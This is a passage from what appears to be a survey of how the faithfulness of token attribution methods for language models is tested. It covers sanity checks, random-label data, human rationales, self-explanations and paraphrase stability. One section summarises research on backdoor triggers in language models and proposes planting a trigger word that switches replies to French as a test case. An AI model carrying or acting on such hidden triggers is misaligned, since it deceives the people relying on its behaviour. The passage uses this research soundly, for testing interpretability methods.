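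All four methods were also biased towards one position when the passages were long. Ablation and integrated gradients tended to favour the later passage, which was nearer the question, while attention and MechLight favoured the earlier one. The bias remained when Sun and colleagues swapped the passages, so the content did not cause it. The bias could come from the attribution methods or from the models.

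MechLight leads, but it must be given the rival answer in advance, which someone explaining an ordinary reply usually would not know. It also selects its attention head according to where the answer came from, which may explain some of its success in telling the sources apart. The answer key may also be wrong about some answers. "Ankara" can only have come from the passage, but "Newport", which counts as an answer from memory, appears in both the passage and the question, so a model could have copied it.

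### Scrambling the model

A model with random weights has learned nothing, so a faithful heat map for it should differ from the trained model's map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this to test heat maps for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the new maps with the original. In a second test, they trained a model on shuffled image labels until it had memorised over 95% of the labels, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained model.

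Plain gradient maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as the gradient passes back through the network, gave nearly the same map no matter how many layers were random. Its maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model, so they probably reflected the photograph more than the classifier.

For integrated gradients and input times gradient, the result depended on whether the comparison included signs. If three scores change from 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1 to −0.6, 0.3 and −0.1, the rank correlation is 1 for their absolute values but −1 for the signed scores. In the experiment, the absolute values remained similar as many layers were randomized, while the signed correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image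 and text classification* (2021) reports the same rapid fall for integrated gradients on an image classifier. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input, so the outline of the picture remains visible in the scores even when the gradients are meaningless. Word embeddings could have a similar effect if some tokens have much longer vectors than others.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the way the test measures similarity. A common choice for pictures is the structural similarity index, which contains the factor

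$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If a method returns pure noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity. A noisy method therefore scores very well whether or not it reflects the model. The same problem arises with text, where a program that gave random scores to the words of a prompt would have an average rank correlation of zero between its scores before and after scrambling.

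They also object that scrambling may leave much of the model's behaviour intact. If the early layers discard part of the input, no later layer can respond to it, and a faithful map should leave that part blank before and after the later layers are randomised. Some networks also have connections that carry a signal unchanged past a layer. In one such network, randomising a single layer left the output scores clearly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should have stayed similar. When Binder and colleagues blurred patches of the images instead, guided backpropagation predicted the effect better than plain gradients did, although it had done much worse on the scrambling test.

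*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) attributes part of the original sanity-check results to the choice of task. The study used images that each contained a digit and a shape, and trained one model to label them by the digit alone and another by the shape alone. A good map therefore has to highlight a different object for each model. Plain and guided backpropagation both did this, and both produced different maps for a random network. Knowing the true cause makes this a clearer test than scrambling alone, because it specifies which object each map should highlight.

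With short prompts, two maps can rank the words similarly by chance. Five words can be ranked in 120 orders, and five of those have a rank correlation of at least 0.9 with any given order. About one scrambled map in 24 would therefore look almost unchanged, so an investigator needs to average over many prompts. A method is hard to defend if its maps stay the same when the model's outputs have changed completely, but maps that do change may still mark the wrong words.

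### Data with nothing to find

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, instead removed the cause from the data by generating texts of 20 randomly arranged tokens and labelling them at random. One dataset contained only full stops and commas, another mixed full stops with the words "table" and "the", and a third contained the same set of punctuation marks in a different order in each text. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a more recent and somewhat larger model of the same kind, ten times each per dataset. The models predicted at about chance level. Because no position or symbol helped predict the label, an unbiased attribution method should rank each one first about equally often.

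Kamp and colleagues measured the departure from this with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for two identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Here are the position results for the data with full stops and commas and the symbol results for the varied punctuation:

| Method | Position: BERT | Position: ModernBERT | Symbol: BERT | Symbol: ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
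| Partition SHAP, a Shapley method | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients times input | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

A method that chose the same position three quarters of the time and spread its other choices evenly would have a distance of about 0.66. The plain gradient reached that value for ModernBERT and strongly favoured the start of the text. Integrated gradients was more even across positions but chose full stops more often than commas. Its symbol bias on that dataset was 0.10, about the same as choosing the full stop 62% of the time. For BERT, position bias tended to be towards the end of the text. ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT in 13 of 18 comparisons but more symbol bias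 in 15 of 18.

The attribution methods may not be responsible for all of this bias, even though the data contained no signal. A model trained on noise may still have become biased through chance patterns in its training sample or through earlier training, and an accurate map would show that bias. The bias also varied between training runs. Kamp and colleagues therefore describe it as a joint product of method, model and random seed, and compare methods on the same models to estimate how much the method contributes. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the method that differed most from the others also had the greatest position bias. This agreement is partly arithmetic, because when most methods spread attribution almost evenly across positions, a method that is far from even will also be far from the other methods.

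Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not detect the bias. On the varied punctuation, the average change in probability was between −0.07 and 0.01 for every method, including the plain gradient. These small changes correctly showed that no token mattered much to the models, but they would not have revealed that a heat map always darkens the opening word.

Kamp and colleagues also trained the same models to recognise statements about causes, which both did almost perfectly. Each text contained three sentences, all or none of which described a cause, and the data included all six possible sentence orders. BERT's maps were slightly biased towards the last sentence. With BERT, LIME mostly highlighted causal verbs such as "produce" and "weaken". With ModernBERT, integrated gradients also highlighted causal verbs, along with punctuation and words like "the". The position biases were generally smaller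 than on the random data, though three sentences leave less room for bias than 20 positions.

### Testing the tests

When the true cause is known, researchers can also check whether a faithfulness test works. Chan and colleagues (2022) defined a test's diagnosticity as how often it scores a true explanation better than a false one, and used random token scores as the false explanations. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) extends the idea to explanations that models write in words, for which random text would not make a meaningful false explanation.

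They make two versions of a model that give the same answer for different reasons. In one version Rihanna is a researcher, and in the other she is a lawyer. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, both should answer no. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is then true of one version and false of the other. For a test F and a set Z of such pairs,

$$D(F)=\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(u,v)\in Z}\mathbf 1\big[F(u)>F(v)\big]$$

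where u is the true explanation and v the false one. A test that gave random scores would get 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava tried seven tests on Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using fact checks, analogies, counting questions and questions that need several steps. One of the seven, CC-SHAP, works both on reasoning written before the answer and on explanations written after it. Averaging the eight results for each test gives this ranking:

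| Test | What it examines | Range | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, reasoning first | Whether prompt tokens have similar Shapley scores for the answer and the explanation | 0.32–0.94 | 0.56 |
| Paraphrasing | Whether the answer survives a rewording of the reasoning | 0.51–0.61 | 0.55 |
| CC-SHAP, answer first | The same comparison of Shapley scores | 0.35–0.90 | 0.55 |
| Adding mistakes | Whether errors in the reasoning change the answer | 0.41–0.60 | 0.51 |
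| Filler tokens | Whether replacing the reasoning with dots changes the answer | 0.27–0.82 | 0.49 |
| Early answering | Whether cutting the reasoning short changes the answer | 0.29–0.75 | 0.46 |
| Simulatability | Whether the explanation helps another model predict the answer | 0.01–0.08 | 0.02 |
| Counterfactual edits | Whether the explanation mentions an inserted word that changed the answer | 0.00 | 0.00 |

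Paraphrasing was the most consistent test, although it was significantly better than chance in only five of its eight results. The last two tests have only a few possible outcomes, so the two explanations usually tie, and a tie counts as a failure. Their scores near zero therefore do not mean that they score false explanations higher. Using the change in probability instead of a yes-or-no result raised the filler-token test's score from 0.008 to 0.824 on Qwen's fact checks, but the same version scored only 0.280 on Gemma's.

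The explanations assumed to be true are not always reliable. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava try to alter the information the model uses by adding a statement to its prompt, but the statement may have no effect. They therefore measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to the true explanation than to the false one. It did so nearly always for fact checks but less than half the time for analogies. The highest and lowest CC-SHAP results both come from the analogies, so the 0.94 is weak evidence for CC-SHAP. Editing Qwen's weights instead of its prompt gave lower scores overall but a similar pattern across the tests.

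None of this directly measures comprehensiveness or sufficiency, but planted tokens would make that possible. With a single-token shortcut, comprehensiveness should nearly always be higher for the planted token than for a random word. Two redundant planted tokens would be a harder case, since marking only one doesn't raise comprehensiveness.

### From a planted word to an ordinary instruction

In most of these experiments, one or two tokens determine the result. In an ordinary instruction, many words each shift the reply a little, so a method's fixed biases matter more. For example, a method might add 0.2 to the score of the opening word in every prompt. A planted token with an effect of 0.9 would still rank first. But if ten words, including the opening one, each had an effect of 0.1, the opening word would score 0.3 and look three times as important as any other.

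A method that finds one planted rule may miss another. On the same reviews, input times gradient found every single-token shortcut in the LSTM but only 35% of the tokens in the context rule. A failure is therefore more informative than a success. If a method misses a verified shortcut, an investigator has good reason not to use it to search for similar shortcuts in the same model. Finding the shortcut justifies some trust in the method for that search, but not for explaining how a prompt's wording shaped a long reply.

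Even that trust depends on ruling out simple shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues used artificial tokens that were rare by design, so a program that marked the rarest words in each text would have done very well without looking at the model. Attribution tests could guard against this by using decoys, as in a study of backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) searches a model's weights for trigger phrases, without using prompt attribution. The researchers also trained decoy phrases that share some of the trigger's wording but lead to ordinary behaviour. They count a search as successful only if the top candidate, out of 49,152 tokens, belongs to the real trigger, and they repeat some designs with several random seeds.

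For an open-ended instruction, the experimenter also has to choose a target that matches the planted behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines language models with a trigger that makes them reply in French. Its target is the difference between the model's scores for French and English openings, which it attributes to internal features instead of prompt tokens. Features in late layers can score high because they help to produce French words, even when changing them does not control the backdoor. Similarly, if the attached report contains French phrases, a prompt attribution may give them high scores for supplying the words of the reply, even though the trigger determined the language.

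A suitable test might train a model to reply in French whenever an instruction contains the word "harbour", with "harbourmaster" as a decoy. The rest of the instruction would need to determine the content of the reply, or the test would be little more than classification. Software can identify the language, and replies to about a hundred instructions with the word and a hundred without it would show whether the model has learned the rule. For an image generator, the planted word could add an umbrella to the picture, which would be checked across many seeds.

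Verification requires more replies when the influence is spread over several words. Suppose that four planted words are each meant to raise the probability of a French reply by 0.2. They can appear in 16 combinations, so generating a hundred replies for each combination takes 1,600 replies for one instruction. Training is unlikely to produce exactly the intended effects, so attributions would have to be checked against the measured ones. If the effects add up, a faithful attribution should reproduce their sizes as well as their order. If they interact, the correct leave-one-out values will differ from the correct Shapley values.

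Another option is to write the rule into the prompt itself, for example "If the request mentions a harbour, reply in French". This needs no training and works on any model that reliably follows such rules. Both the rule and the mention of a harbour then cause the French reply, because deleting either one brings the reply back to English. Scoring against an answer key that lists only "harbour" would wrongly penalise an attribution for marking the rule.

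## Agreement with people and with the model's own account

Attributions can also be compared with the words in the input that people think justify the answer. Collecting these markings is easier than planting a cause in a model and verifying it. However, they record what people consider good evidence, and the model may have relied on something else, so readers can easily mistake good agreement for a sign of faithfulness. A similar doubt arises when a second language model judges the highlighted words, or when the model being explained lists the words that mattered.

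### Scoring overlap with human-marked words

Intersection over union (IoU) compares two sets of tokens, the rationale A and the human-marked tokens H:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap H|}{|A\cup H|}$$

The overlap score is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Computing it requires choosing how many top-scoring tokens count as the rationale. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require this choice. It is the probability that a randomly chosen marked token has a higher attribution score than a randomly chosen unmarked one, with ties counting as half. Random attribution scores give an average AUROC of 0.5, and a map that ranks every marked token above every unmarked one gets 1.

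The heat map in the first section gave the words of "Summarise the report in French" the scores 0.14, 0.03, 0.17, 0.06 and 0.60. Suppose people mark "in" and "French" as the words that determine the language. The two highest-scoring words are "French" and "report", so the marked and top-scoring sets share one of three distinct words, and the IoU is 0.33. AUROC compares each marked word with each unmarked word, which makes six pairs. "French" outscores all three unmarked words and "in" outscores only "the", so AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. If people mark only "French", AUROC rises to 1, while IoU is 0.5 for the top two words and 1 for the top word alone. The results therefore depend on how many words people mark as well as on the map.

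A high score is also ambiguous. A classifier might correctly label the review "A tender, funny film from Northlight" as positive. People would mark "tender" and "funny". The classifier may rely on those words, or it may have learned that reviews of films from Northlight, an invented studio, are usually positive.

| | Model relies on "tender" and "funny" | Model relies on "Northlight" |
|---|---|---|
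| Map marks "tender" and "funny" | High overlap, faithful | High overlap, unfaithful |
| Map marks "Northlight" | No overlap, unfaithful | No overlap, faithful |

Overlap is the same in both columns of each row, so it can't show which column is the true one. Neither can the model's accuracy, because the label is correct in both columns. A program that highlights adjectives without running the model would get a perfect overlap score here. A faithful map would score zero if the model relied on irrelevant words, as the newsgroup classifier did with "Posting". Keyword accuracy in the gSMILE evaluation, covered in a later section, has the same problem.

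Deleting "Northlight" and rerunning the model would help to separate the two columns. After that test, the human markings add little to the case for faithfulness.

### Overlap and removal tests on the same maps

Basu and Chakraborty measured whether maps that agree with people also do better in a removal test. They used e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which people marked the words that show whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair, they computed the IoU between the marked words and the top 20% of tokens, then correlated it with the win rate against random words:

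| Model | Attribution method | Correlation | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Attention | 0.016 | 462 |
| GPT-2 | Gradient | −0.018 | 493 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Attention | 0.033 | 370 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Gradient | 0.019 | 487 |
| Mistral-7B | Attention | 0.016 | 351 |
| Mistral-7B | Gradient | 0.012 | 485 |

All six correlations are below 0.04 in absolute value, and none differs significantly from zero. With about 400 examples per model, the comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14, so it could easily have missed a weaker one. But even a correlation of 0.14 would mean that overlap accounts for only about 2% of the variation in win rates, far too little for overlap to replace the removal test.

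The GPT-2 results are the least surprising. In a separate test with three wordings of the prompt, GPT-2 got between 31% and 34% of its e-SNLI answers right, about what guessing among three labels would achieve. People marked evidence for the correct label, and there is no particular reason to expect a model that is guessing to use that evidence.

IoU is also a coarse measure on short texts. For a sentence pair with 25 tokens, the rationale has five, so if people marked three, IoU can only be 0, 0.14, 0.33 or 0.60. This coarseness tends to weaken correlations. Each correlation also compares sentence pairs within one model and method, so it doesn't show whether methods with higher average overlap have higher average win rates.

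### Asking another model to recover the answer

Human markings are expensive, and most prompts have none. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) proposes a substitute called answerability. A judge, which is a separate language model with 70 billion parameters, receives only the half of a prompt's words with the highest attribution scores and has to produce the most probable one-word completion of the full prompt. The answerability rate is the share of prompts for which the judge gives the right word. The answerability score adds up the attribution that the selected words received for those prompts.

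They introduced the measure alongside an attribution method, also called Noiser, which adds random noise to the embedding of one token at a time. For each token, a search finds the largest amount of noise that leaves the model's predicted word unchanged. Noiser then applies the smallest of these amounts, k, to every token in turn and records the fall in the probability of the predicted word:

$$\phi_i=p(x)-p(x_i+k\,n)$$

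Here n is the random noise, and the last term is the probability when only token i is noisy. Noise this small is meant to keep the altered inputs close to the model's training data.

The answerability test used factual prompts such as "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of", with "basketball" as the answer. These are averages over six models with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters:

| Method | Faithfulness | Answerability rate | Answerability score |
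|---|---|---|---|
| Noiser | 1.81 | 45% | 0.44 |
| Input times gradient | 0.59 | 31% | 0.23 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 20% | 0.14 |
| Occlusion | 0.46 | 51% | 0.36 |
| LIME | 0.44 | 39% | 0.28 |
| Attention, last layer | −0.04 | 31% | 0.17 |

The faithfulness column combines Soft-NS and Soft-NC, each compared with random scores on a logarithmic scale, so zero means no better than random. Integrated gradients and occlusion have almost the same faithfulness, but the judge recovered the answer from 20% of the prompts with one and 51% with the other. Last-layer attention did no better than random on faithfulness but matched the answerability rate of input times gradient. The faithfulness figures are also limited because they use the uncorrected measures, which Huang and Chan found to depend on how much text each method keeps.

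A successful recovery shows that the highlighted words contain enough information for the judge to guess the answer. A large model given "LeBron", "James" and "sport" will probably produce "basketball" from facts in its own training. It would do so even if the small model being explained had ignored the name and picked a common sport. A failure is just as hard to interpret, because the small model may have relied on words that mean little to the judge. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues themselves describe answerability as a measure of plausibility.

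They also kept only the prompts that the explained model completed correctly, so a judge who knew the right answer would also predict the model's output. Prompts that the model got wrong would be more revealing, because the judge could match the model's output only if the highlighted words pointed to the mistake. A comparison with a randomly chosen half of the words would also help, since many prompts are still easy to complete with half their words missing.

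Another problem with the answerability score is that it rises when a method concentrates its attribution on fewer words. If all of a method's attribution scores are positive, squaring them and rescaling them to the same total usually raises the answerability score, even though the order of the words and the answerability rate stay the same.

### Asking the model which words mattered

An instruction-following model can also explain its own answer. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) distinguish three forms of self-explanation that software can check. The model can list the important words, erase them from the text, or edit the text so that its answer would change. A list of words resembles the highest-scoring tokens in an attribution, but the model writes it as ordinary text, with no guarantee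 that it reflects how the model produced the answer.

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) ran an early check of these lists in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*. They asked models to list the words without which nobody could determine the sentiment of a film review. Software replaced those words with "[REDACTED]", and the same model classified the result in a new conversation, so that its earlier answer could not influence it. The prompt allowed the answer "unknown", and the list passed if the model could no longer classify the review.

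The results varied with the model, the task and the form of explanation. On film reviews, edited texts were the most faithful form for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and erased texts for the larger Falcon model. Word lists from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 did well on two of four tasks, but not on film reviews. Madsen and colleagues concluded in 2024 that people should not trust self-explanations in general.

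This check can fail a list that is mostly right. A long review may contain ten words of praise, and a list of eight of them fails if the other two still reveal the sentiment. The check would also pass a list of every word in the review, although the researchers did not see models erase whole texts in practice. A pass therefore doesn't show that the listed words mattered more than the others. Comparing the list with a random list of the same size would test that.

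More recent models still often fail the check. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, studied quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. At full precision, the share of word lists on e-SNLI that were faithful ranged from 36% for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model, with 7 billion parameters, to 62% for the one with 32 billion. Quantisation lowered the average for every model, by 0.5 to 5.3 percentage points. The models differed from each other by much more than this, so the choice of model could matter more than the choice of precision.

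### Named features tested against behaviour

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), published in September 2026 by a team at the bank BNY, is a more detailed test of proprietary models. It uses two tasks with 100 invented cases each. In one, a model reads a client profile with 18 features, such as age and financial goals, and recommends one of 13 financial advisors. In the other, it rates the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5. Each prompt combines a harmless request with three or four risky passages from categories such as profanity or attempts to extract data. After each decision, the model ranks the three features that influenced the decision most.

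The test then changes the input and repeats the decision M, usually three times per change. For a feature f and an original decision y,

$$\mathrm{PN}(f)=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[M(x_{-f})\neq y\big],\qquad \mathrm{PS}(f)=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[M(x_{+f})=y\big]$$

PN, the necessity score, is the share of runs in which changing the feature changes the decision. Software replaces a client feature's value with a very different one, or deletes the risky passage from a prompt. PS, the sufficiency score, is the share of runs in which the decision stays the same when the feature is kept and the other client features or risky passages are removed. The list of advisors or the harmless request always stays. High values on both measures mean a strong influence, unlike in *ERASER*, where low sufficiency is good.

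| | Choosing an advisor | Rating a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of stated order with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation of stated order with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| An unnamed feature had higher necessity than the weakest named one | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An unnamed feature had higher sufficiency than the weakest named one | 58.1% | 8.9% |

These are averages over eight settings: three Claude models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 with four levels of reasoning effort. The correlations for individual settings ranged from 0.014 to 0.755.

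The lists clearly contain some information. If all 18 client features had different scores, three picked at random would be the strongest three only once in 816 tries, whereas the models' lists left out no stronger feature in over 40% of cases. The 57.6% may also make the lists look somewhat worse than they are. Each score comes from only three runs, so any of the 15 unnamed features could outscore the weakest named one by chance. A single ordering also can't closely match both the necessity and sufficiency rankings of the named client features, since the correlation between them was only 0.18 to 0.35.

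The explanations were more accurate about a model's general behavior than about single decisions. Across the 18 client features, the correlation between how often the models named a feature and its average necessity was 0.903. An auditor could therefore learn a good deal from many explanations together but still be misled by any one of them. The explanations were a less accurate guide to general behavior on risky prompts, where the models named jailbreak attempts (efforts to get around a model's safety rules) most often, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more influence on both measures.

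More reasoning improved the choice of features but did not consistently improve their order. As GPT-5.4's reasoning effort rose from none to high, the share of advisor lists that left out a feature with higher sufficiency fell from 76% to 40%. The correlation between stated order and necessity rose from 0.194 to 0.452 at medium effort, then fell to 0.353 at high effort.

Some of the measured necessity may reflect wording more than the named feature. In a check with two Claude models, Pawar and colleagues replaced a risky passage with another from the same category. The risk rating still changed in about 31% of runs, about equally often for the features named first, second and third. Even a one-point change in the rating counts as a different decision.

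A model's explanations vary much less between runs when the prompt gives it a fixed list of feature names than when it chooses its own words. Before the main experiment, the team measured positional instability, the share of the three positions in which the text of the named feature changes when the model receives the same input again. Instability was 0.929 for advisors and 0.858 for risky prompts when the models chose their own words, and 0.235 and 0.240 when they had to choose from the list. A fixed list prevents "investible assets" and "the client's wealth" from counting as different features, so much of the improvement may come from removing paraphrases.

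It also gives software a definite feature to change, which the behavioural test needs. But the fall to 0.235 is not evidence that the names are right, as the team warns, and neither is agreement between models. The four GPT-5.4 settings ranked their shared features almost identically for advisors, with an agreement of 0.936, but their stated rankings agreed only moderately with what changed their decisions.

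### Whether explanations help people

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats utility as a third property besides faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation has utility if it helps people do something, such as make better decisions. A demanding test of a token attribution's utility would be whether people who see it can predict the model's behavior better than people who don't.

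People should predict the model's output on changed inputs, because the highlighted words can reveal the original output. Anyone who sees "tender" and "funny" highlighted will guess that the classifier called the review positive, even if it relied on "Northlight". If people are instead asked what the model will do once "tender" and "funny" are removed, a convincing but unfaithful map would lead them to the wrong prediction. Such a study needs about 350 independent predictions with the map and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% correct.

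Trust ratings are easier to collect but can't replace this test. Wang and colleagues asked 48 people to rate written explanations and edited texts for trustworthiness and coherence on a five-point scale. The edited texts were meant to change the model's answer, so software could check whether they did. For the largest Qwen model, average trust in the edited texts fell from 4.30 at full precision to 3.04 with one form of 4-bit quantisation. The share of edited texts that changed the model's answer on the same dataset barely changed, from 61.2% to 61.4%. Each average rests on only about 30 ratings, but this is a clear example of trust falling by more than a point with no loss of faithfulness.

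Answerability uses language models in place of people, and the same study gives a reason to be careful about doing so. Three judge models rated the same explanations that the participants rated. The models largely agreed with one another, but their agreement with people was weak or negative, and never statistically significant. This doesn't refute answerability, because rating an explanation is a different task from recovering a missing word, but a claim that answerability matches human judgement would need its own comparison with people.

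Plausibility still matters to people who use attributions. A map of a 400-token prompt might predict the effect of every deletion correctly but spread its scores over punctuation and fragments of words, so that the person who wrote the prompt has no idea what to change. Merging fragments into words or phrases can make such a map readable, but the merged scores need their own removal test. If two maps do equally well in these tests, it makes sense to choose the one that people find clearer.

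## Stability when the prompt changes slightly

If someone replaces "report" with "document" in a prompt and the heat map changes, an auditor needs to know whether the model behaved differently or the map was wrong. The auditor can't tell from a stability score alone, and the score also depends on how the investigator compares two prompts that contain different words.

### Comparing two attributions

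Suppose that an attribution method returns these invented scores for two wordings of the same request:

| Summarise | the | report | in | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.60 |

| Give | a | French | summary | of | the | document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

Jaccard overlap, J, is the intersection over union from the previous section, applied to the top-scoring words of two maps. The top three words are "French", "report" and "Summarise" for the first prompt, and "French", "document" and "summary" for the second. Software that requires exact spelling finds one shared word out of five distinct words, so J = 0.20. If it first matches "report" with "document" and "Summarise" with "summary", all three agree and J = 1. The choice of matching method also affects how to read the Jaccard scores for gSMILE in a later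 section.

To match words, the investigator usually joins word pieces into whole words, pairs the words that have the same role, and decides what to do with words that have no partner. Each step can change the result. In this example, "Summarise" corresponds to "Give" and "summary" together, whose scores add up to 0.21. This total is higher than the score for "document", so J is 1/3 if only the top two words count. J would be 1 if "Summarise" were matched with "summary" alone.

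"In", "a" and "of" have no match in the other prompt. Leaving them out does little harm here because their scores are tiny, but it would hide a serious change if half of the attribution had moved to one of them. The share of attribution on unmatched words is therefore worth reporting. Replacing single words with synonyms avoids most of these problems because every position keeps its match, but users reword their prompts more freely than that.

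Short prompts also produce high overlap by chance. If two maps each mark three words at random in a five-word prompt, their average Jaccard overlap is 0.46. If each marks five words at random in a fifty-word prompt, the average is about 0.06. An overlap of 0.5 is therefore close to chance for the short prompt but well above it for the long one.

Rank correlation uses the whole order instead of a top-scoring set. With "Give" and "summary" combined, four units match across the two prompts, and only "Summarise" and "report" change places. The rank correlation is 0.8, whether their scores were nearly equal or far apart.

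A local Lipschitz constant also takes the size of the changes into account. It is the largest change in the scores per unit of change in the prompt, among prompts x′ close to x:

$$L(x)=\max_{x'\ \text{near}\ x}\ \frac{\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert}{d(x,x')}$$

Suppose replacing "report" with "document" changes the first map to 0.10, 0.03, 0.12, 0.60 and 0.15, so that most of the weight moves from "French" to "in". The absolute changes add up to 1.08. The ratio for this pair is 1.08 if d counts replaced words, or 2.16 if d is a distance between word vectors and the two nouns are 0.5 apart. Dividing all the attribution scores by ten would also divide L by ten, so methods should be compared using scores on a common scale. Nobody can test every rewording, so the largest ratio found is only a lower bound on L.

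*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) introduces an attribution method for text generators and measures its stability with two tests. The first repeatedly adds random noise to the token embeddings and averages the standard deviation of each token's score. The second compares attributions for active and passive versions of a sentence. With the Phi-3 medium model, HETA was more stable than the competing methods on both tests. The noise test changes no words, which makes it easy to automate but means it doesn't show how attributions respond to rewording.

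### How far the output itself changes

Attributions may change because the model's answer changed. Huang, Padó and Weeber (July 2026) measured such changes in answers in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, using 239 policy statements. Four open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7. The researchers then reworded the statements without changing their meaning, for example by putting "organizers should be able to request a certificate" in the passive voice or replacing "request" with "make a request".

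They drew 30 answers per prompt, which let them separate the effect of wording from variation between runs. For a component with variance V, the typical difference between two answers is √(2V). The differences below, on the seven-point scale, are calculated from the published variances using this formula. The number before each slash is the difference between wordings, and the number after it is the difference between repeated answers to one rewritten prompt.

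| Rewrite | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive voice | 1.11 / 0.32 | 0.62 / 0.32 | 0.68 / 0.47 | 0.40 / 0.32 |
| "It is … that" | 1.23 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.28 | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.60 / 0.32 |
| "What … is" | 1.20 / 0.32 | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.84 / 0.51 | 0.57 / 0.35 |
| "Make a request" | 0.63 / 0.35 | 0.53 / 0.24 | 0.58 / 0.49 | 0.28 / 0.28 |

Wording usually affected answers more than repetition did, and the larger model in each family was less sensitive to wording. The topic mattered even more. For the smallest Gemma model, answers to different statements typically differed by more than two points. The study's highest flip rates, from 14% to 27% depending on the model, came from rewrites that reversed a statement's meaning. For these rewrites, a flip means that the model failed to reverse its answer, so the rates do not measure instability under paraphrase.

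Huang and colleagues also looked for where in the model the shift occurs. They ran a rewritten statement through the model, replaced one internal activation with the corresponding one from the original statement, and checked whether the original answer returned. Replacing the full output of a middle or late layer at the last prompt position worked best. This is not very surprising, since that output combines nearly everything the model has computed for its answer up to that point. The experiment shows where a replacement is enough to restore the answer, but it doesn't identify the words that caused the shift, so it can't be used to check whether a prompt attribution is correct.

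Two other studies found smaller effects. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used a Gemini model to label work tasks by their exposure to automation and tested three rewordings of its system prompt on 1,000 tasks. Between 84.3% and 88.7% of the labels agreed with the original on whether a task was exposed at all. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 dilemmas about what to protect first, such as a dog or a watercolour left out in the rain, and used only paraphrases that two judge models had approved. None of the four models tested changed its overall rate of choices by a statistically reliable amount.

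The overall rate can stay the same when prompts are paraphrased even if individual answers change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. A paraphrase test of attributions therefore has to compare the outputs for each pair of prompts.

### Three reasons why an attribution may move

If rewording the prompt switches the reply to English, the attribution for the reply's language should also change. The model is doing something different, and the new attribution map may be correct.

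The model can also give the same reply while relying on different words. Suppose someone rewords "Summarise the report in French for our Paris office" as "Our Paris office needs a French summary of the report". The model might reply in French to the first prompt because of the word "French", but to the second because of "Paris", and would still do so if "French" were deleted from the second prompt. A faithful attribution would then shift from "French" to "Paris", even though both replies are in French.

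Finally, the attribution may be a poor estimate. Some methods use random sampling, which introduces error that can be detected by repeating the computation. A gradient involves no sampling, but it can still change sharply between two prompts that the model treats alike, and repeating the computation does not reveal this error.

There is some evidence that a model's internal processing stays fairly similar when a prompt is reworded. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compared the features a model uses for the same entity in differently phrased prompts. The features' Jaccard overlap was well above chance in every domain, particularly in early layers. This makes a complete change in what the model relies on less likely on average, but the investigator still has to test for one in a given pair of prompts.

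### Telling the reasons apart

The investigator first computes the attribution for the original prompt perhaps ten times, with different random draws, and compares all 45 pairs of maps. Their average similarity is the noise floor, the best agreement to expect between two wordings even if the model treats them identically. The reworded prompt needs its own ten runs.

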